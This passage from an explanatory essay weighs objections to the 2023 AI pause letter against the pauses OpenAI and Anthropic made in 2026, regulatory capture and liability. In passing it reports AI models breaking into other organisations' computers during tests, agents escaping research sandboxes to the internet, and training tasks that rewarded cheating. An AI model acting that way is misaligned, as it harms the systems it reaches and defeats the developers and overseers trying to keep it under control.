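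Other commenters worried about fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controlled the AI. Bostrom's models exclude such outcomes because he gives every year of life a positive value. If 1,400 years of misery were as bad as 1,400 good years were good, each percentage point of misery risk would cancel a percentage point of the chance of success. A launch with a 30% chance of success and a 30% chance of lasting misery would then be worse than no launch. Bostrom's simple model would strongly favour a launch with the same chance of success and a 70% chance of death.

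Several readers also complained that he modelled better medicine but did not estimate how likely it was to arrive without superintelligence. He replied, without giving a probability, that progress in ageing research or cryonics would be a good way to make longer delays worthwhile, but that ageing research had been slow and few people sign up for cryonics. A reader who expects effective treatments within twenty years should therefore accept a longer delay than he recommends in his main tables.

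### Counting future generations

According to Futurism, Bostrom told Levy that he had been very concerned about extinction preventing all future births, but that in his paper he considers what would be best for people who already exist.

Bostrom's earlier work gave future generations much more weight. "Astronomical Waste" (2003) concluded that, on the impersonal view, even a very long delay in technology can be worthwhile if it lowers existential risk, because the future could be so long. If civilisation could last a billion years at a steady size, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to 10 million years. A ten-year delay would need to lower the risk by only a millionth of a percentage point. Häggström quotes a 2013 paper in which Bostrom valued a reduction of that size at more than a hundred million human lives.

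The impersonal view still recommends launching eventually, because something else might destroy civilisation in the meantime. Bostrom's formula can give a rough estimate of the best wait if we replace the yearly risk of death with the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. Suppose that risk is 0.1% a year, that a successful launch removes it, and that *k* is again 0.1. The target for AI risk is then about 1%, compared with 19% in the person-affecting model. Reaching it takes 39 years from a starting risk of 50%, and 23 years from 10%. People who agree on every fact about AI could therefore disagree by decades about when to launch it, depending on whether they count future generations.

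Bostrom planned to include an impersonal analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* but left it out to keep the paper from growing even longer. His note to the online version says the analysis may never get done. On LessWrong he defended the narrower view by pointing out that voters and governments spend much more on living citizens than on people who might exist in the distant future. His critics answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any.

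The critics' distinction matters a lot even to someone who mostly cares about the living. One commenter modified the model to suppose that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. In the example with a starting risk of 50% and *k* at 0.1, the best wait would then grow from nine and a half years to about twenty, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to 7%. People alive today would still have a life expectancy of about 800 years.

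## Whether a pause would work, and what the objectors proposed instead

Several objectors doubted that anyone could hold AI back even for six months. They expected a pause to stop only the laboratories that chose to obey it.

### Falling behind

Kurzweil worried that laboratories that paused would fall far behind. Goertzel wrote that if American companies slowed down, China could "fairly easily overtake" them in large language models, and that it had no qualms about using its best AI for espionage and war. Those who paused would also lose their chance to guide the technology.

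A laboratory that pauses for six months loses six months of its lead, so it falls behind only if it was less than six months ahead. In March 2023 OpenAI had just released GPT-4, Chinese companies had nothing comparable on sale, and the United States had been restricting exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since the previous October. The Future of Life Institute's staff therefore had some reason to say that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, though an open-ended pause would have used up any lead.

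Goertzel's warning about China is less alarming if he was right that language models cannot become AGI. A country that overtook the United States in language models would gain a valuable commercial and military tool, but that would not win it the race to AGI.

He took a bleaker version of the objection from Eric Raymond, a programmer and open-source advocate. Raymond argued that if AGI becomes an existential risk beyond some threshold, competition for power will push humanity past it with or without a moratorium. In Raymond's view, a moratorium would only keep the public ignorant of what labs were doing and hand the strongest AI to "the most secretive and paranoid of power-seekers".

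If Raymond is right that a moratorium would not slow AGI, it would not delay AGI's benefits either, and nobody would die waiting for them. Yet Goertzel quotes him in the same essay that gives the figure of 130,000 deaths a day. The more easily developers can evade a pause, the fewer deaths it would cause through delay. An objector can still argue that a pause would hold back useful products from law-abiding companies while secret projects continued, but then society would lose the value of those products, not the value of AGI.

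Raymond also assumed that without a moratorium the public would know what happens inside laboratories, but by late 2026 it knew only part of it. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believed it was no longer safe to release their companies' most powerful internal systems. In *The Oligarch Control Problem* (2025), published on his blog dw2, Wood warned that a small number of people will control systems close to AGI, a danger he thought deserved as much attention as misaligned superintelligence. Secrecy and concentrated power therefore count against a moratorium only to the extent that it would make them worse.

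### Could a pause have covered everyone?

The institute had an answer to all three men. It wanted a verifiable pause by all key actors, with a government moratorium as a fallback, so that no laboratory would fall behind by stopping. The objectors were criticising a partial pause, which the institute had not requested. But their criticism still applies if a partial pause was the most anyone could have achieved in 2023.

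A laboratory might prefer that everyone pause rather than nobody, yet still gain most by continuing while the others pause. Promises are therefore not enough, and each laboratory needs a way to check that its rivals have stopped. Inspectors in 2023 would have known where to look, because few companies could train a model more powerful than GPT-4 and they needed enormous data centres to do it. But there were no inspectors, and nobody had agreed on what limit to enforce or who could enter the buildings.

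Three years after the letter, 1,171 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world still lacked the technical and governance tools to slow the whole field. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have proposed an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research. They make verification central because the parties do not trust one another. Governments would probably need longer than six months just to negotiate such an agreement.

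Competition law is another obstacle, since rivals who agree to produce less may be forming a cartel. *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a Chinese-language UA.News article on the slowdown proposals of late 2026, reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A moratorium imposed by law avoids this problem, but legislatures are slow. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside oversight of AI and a slower pace of development, and the heads of several rival companies backed him. Ya Libnan reports that eleven weeks later the United States had passed no new law. Those eleven weeks are almost half the length of the pause the letter called for, which was meant to begin immediately.

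A verifiable pause by every key actor was almost certainly impossible in the spring of 2023. A handful of American companies could have paused publicly, though they would have had to trust one another to comply. Controls on hardware might have helped soon afterwards. *Notes from BGI24* (Wood, 2024) describes a discussion at an AI conference about requiring licences for large purchases of advanced chips. Wood thought this could reduce the risk for a few years, until better algorithms and cheaper chips let developers get around it. If he was right, the value of the controls would depend on how well those years were used.

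### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

In 2026 two leading developers stopped some of their work, mostly after their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. OpenAI described its summer pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* cover a further pause in September, and Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* covers a delay Anthropic announced on 30 November.

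| Company | When | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April | Changes to the tasks it uses for reinforcement learning | About a month |
| OpenAI | After the July attack | Some training of its newest models | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | After the July attack | A large reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | After incidents reported in July and August | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and training on higher-risk tasks | Several weeks for most of the training; some tasks were still on hold on 31 August |
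| OpenAI | September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| Anthropic | November | Pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, of its next model | At least six weeks, as planned |

The longest of these, Anthropic's planned delay, is less than a quarter as long as the pause the letter asked for. Amodei said no incident had prompted it. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes his reason, which was to improve the model's alignment and "the security guarding its model weights", the files someone would need to steal to copy the model.

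Neither company has published a full account of the money and time its measures took. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not say how much money or how many weeks. It estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. According to Business Standard, OpenAI later said that the September pause had hurt it competitively. Anthropic did not say how much its measures cost, though that spring it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and stopped work on most new product features.

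Pauses lasting weeks gave the companies time to fix specific faults. During the April freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training tasks for faults, including ones that let a model earn a reward by cheating, and reinstated them only after staff had fixed them. In September OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments. Asianet Newsable reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped and reached the internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before it resumed training. So a short pause need not be what Goertzel called a futile theatrical effort. But these companies were dealing with faults they could fix themselves, whereas the institute's list included new regulators and liability laws.

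OpenAI's figures also show that a partial pause may stop little work. On 7 August the company restricted work on Astra because of its possible hacking ability. Over the next week, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the chips assigned to Astra-class models in the workloads it analysed fell by 59.2%, while those assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, making up about 85% of the difference. The total fell by only about 2% because researchers had mostly switched models. Under the 2023 letter, they could likewise have trained models no more powerful than GPT-4, then used what they learned to build a bigger one after the pause.

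None of this is strong evidence about a general moratorium. The companies chose when to stop and for how long, so they could avoid the pauses that would have hurt them most, and they kept selling their existing products. Nolan (2026) noted in Fortune that Anthropic was the second leading laboratory to disclose a pause, after OpenAI. The two rivals therefore slowed down at around the same time, and neither learned what happens to a company that stops while its main competitor continues. They also announced the summer pauses late, so no rival could have checked that either had really stopped. OpenAI's post on 18 August described a two-week halt in the past tense, and Anthropic had resumed most of its training before it told the public.

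The November delay has the same weakness. Amodei acknowledged, in notes reported by UA.News, that smaller research projects continued and would make up some of the lost time. Anthropic's shares rose by 16% on the day of the announcement, so investors do not seem to have feared a heavy loss. However, a broker recommended the shares that day, which may also have raised the price.

Compared with these pauses, a general moratorium would do less harm to each company's competitive position, because its rivals would stop too. But customers would suffer more because they could not buy a better model from anyone else, and the longer the moratorium lasted, the more a company could gain by cheating.

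### Kurzweil's tailored measures

Kurzweil preferred measures tailored to particular dangers over a pause, and OpenAI's plan for Astra was close to that. The company would offer the model widely but limit its most advanced hacking abilities to selected testers at first. In tests where people tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, before any further safeguards, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company expected the further safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including that of people defending computer systems. Under More's principle, that interruption would count as a harm, but a much smaller one than withholding Astra from everyone.

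Restrictions on customers do not stop a model from escaping while its developer is still testing it, as happened in July. Developers can extend the same approach to their own laboratories. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to use a sealed environment, tell the model exactly what is off limits, check that the task can be solved honestly, and run a monitor that ends the exercise if the model strays.

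All such measures require someone to know which danger to guard against. Anthropic conceded in its later assessment of the incidents that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. Kurzweil's approach therefore works better against familiar dangers such as hacking than against behaviour that nobody has thought to test for. A pause in training also protects against unfamiliar dangers, but only while it lasts.

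### Goertzel's open networks

Goertzel wanted open, democratically governed AGI projects to "move faster than Big Tech". He pointed to Linux and the internet, which companies and governments influence but do not control. SingularityNET and its sister projects would let a large AI system run across many computers with no central controller, owner or regulator. He admitted that decentralisation can spread chaos and destruction, and that democratic control of such a network is hard to design.

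Openness works well against the secrecy that worries Raymond, because outsiders can examine the code and no single company can keep the technology to itself, but it does little to stop an AI system that misbehaves. OpenAI could end the July attack because it controlled the computers its agents were running on. Nobody could do that on a network with no controller, and nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. Those people can also remove its safeguards, a danger that AI safety advocates have long raised, as Ya Libnan notes.

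Defenders of open development could try to protect the targets instead. Wood describes a proposal that the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and Tegmark, who organised the pause letter, have promoted. Under this proposal, tamper-proof hardware at critical facilities, such as laboratories that can make pathogens, would refuse any command that lacked a proof of its safety. The protection would not depend on who had built the AI or whether its makers had obeyed the rules. Wood objects that the designers would have to foresee every dangerous action, and an AI smarter than they are might make a pathogen from unguarded materials that everyone had thought harmless.

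Goertzel's plan would also add a competitor to the race. If his projects moved faster than the big companies, those companies would have one more reason not to slow down.

### More's case against a department of AI

One of More's reasons for objecting to a central AI agency was the lopsided blame he had described in drug regulation. The other was regulatory capture, in which an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules come to serve the industry. In his comment under Wood's post, he called the economist Gordon Tullock's work on this subject vital, but did not say which work he meant.

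Tullock helped found public choice theory, which assumes that people in government pursue their own interests much as people in markets do. In *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), he treated officials as people who seek promotion by pleasing their superiors, so they do what their superiors reward, which may not be what the public needs. In a 1967 paper on tariffs, monopolies and theft, he argued that the harm of a legal privilege includes everything people spend competing for it. If a licensing rule would protect $1 billion of the established AI companies' profits, they would be willing to spend up to $1 billion lobbying for it. Their rivals would spend money opposing it, and none of that spending would make AI safer.

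Amodei's proposals of November 2026 met the same charge. He asked Congress to consider compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators stationed inside laboratories, and government power to block training or release. Ya Libnan reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb such fixed costs and the makers of small custom models cannot. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market eleven days earlier. Amodei wanted the rules to cover only companies at or near the frontier, which would spare small firms, but he left the regulator to decide where the frontier begins, which is the kind of detail companies would lobby over.

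The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of regulatory capture. According to UA.News's summary of his argument, real capture takes years and happens mostly in private, whereas politicians are debating AI in public before a wary electorate. Business also loses power as an issue becomes more prominent, he argues. He may be right about how a law gets passed, but his argument is less reassuring about the technical rules that officials will write years later, when few voters are paying attention.

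More's classic example was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. American utilities ordered almost no new reactors in the three decades after 1978, and regulation did add to the cost and delay. But interest rates were high, demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 frightened the public. The example may show that the agency was too cautious, but it doesn't support his argument about regulatory capture, because an industry that had captured its regulator would hardly have used it to stop its own growth.

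Wood replied by distinguishing local harm from global ruin, which would let regulators make rules stricter as the possible failure grows. He also wanted people to study where regulation had succeeded and failed in other industries. More saw no conflict between these suggestions and his own, but still thought a central agency's incentives would spoil its rules.

Aviation's record partly supports both of them. Under a central regulator, American airlines became extremely safe while their traffic grew enormously, so an agency does not always hold back an industry's growth. Yet the same regulator let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019, killing 346 people. More's argument is a strong reason to keep an AI agency's powers narrow and to let them expire, but it does not show that a country should have no such agency, because that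 depends on whether his alternative would do better.

### A harm too large to sue for

More proposed relying on law that mostly exists already. Besides liability and insurance, he listed product recall, common law remedies, property and contract law, and other ways to compensate accident victims. A court could make a developer pay for the damage its model did, or order it to stop. Property law protects the owner of a server that an AI agent breaks into. A contract can bind customers and outside testers to safety rules. An insurer can charge a careless developer more or refuse to cover it.

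This approach has an advantage over a regulator or a pause because no official has to predict the harm. The developer usually knows most about its system, and if it must pay for accidents, it has a reason to prevent them. Liability works well in cases like the attack on Hugging Face, where the victim is known, the responsible company has admitted its part, and money can repair most of the damage.

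Liability works much less well when the harm is larger than the developer's assets. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer worth $50 billion runs a 1% chance each year of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $50 billion a year, but the company cannot lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $500 million. A safeguard that cost $2 billion a year and halved the risk would spare the public $25 billion of expected harm each year. It would save the company only $250 million a year, so a company that cared only about its profits would not buy it.

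Legal scholars call such a defendant "judgment-proof", and the usual remedy is compulsory insurance. A fair premium in this example would be $50 billion a year, which would make the developer careful. But no insurer could pay a $5 trillion claim, and none has the accident records needed to set the price. Requiring full cover that nobody would sell would amount to a ban. If the law required less, some public body would have to decide how much, and companies would lobby that body too.

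In 1957 private insurers would not cover the full cost of a serious accident in the nuclear industry, the source of More's favourite example, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped what reactor operators could owe. Operators now buy private insurance and share the cost of a larger accident among themselves, up to a total of about $16 billion. This guarantees victims some money, but the cap shifts the risk of a worse accident away from the operators. The companies that wanted to build reactors had pressed for the act, so an industry can influence liability law in its favour, just as it can influence an agency.

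The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a way around the limit on assets. When an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, he would let courts award punitive damages that reflect the catastrophe. The July attack might be such a case. Developers would pay for large risks while they still had the money and the victims were still alive. This works only if smaller failures of the same kind come before a disaster.

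The threat of a lawsuit cannot deter a developer from risking human extinction, because no claimant, court or company would be left afterwards. The only remaining deterrent is the fear of dying along with everyone else, which has not stopped companies whose own leaders describe the danger. The common law also lets courts act before a harm occurs by issuing an injunction, but judges usually grant one only if the person asking can show that serious harm is likely and imminent. To stop a training run, that person would have to prove what a model will do before it has been trained, mostly from evidence that the developer holds.
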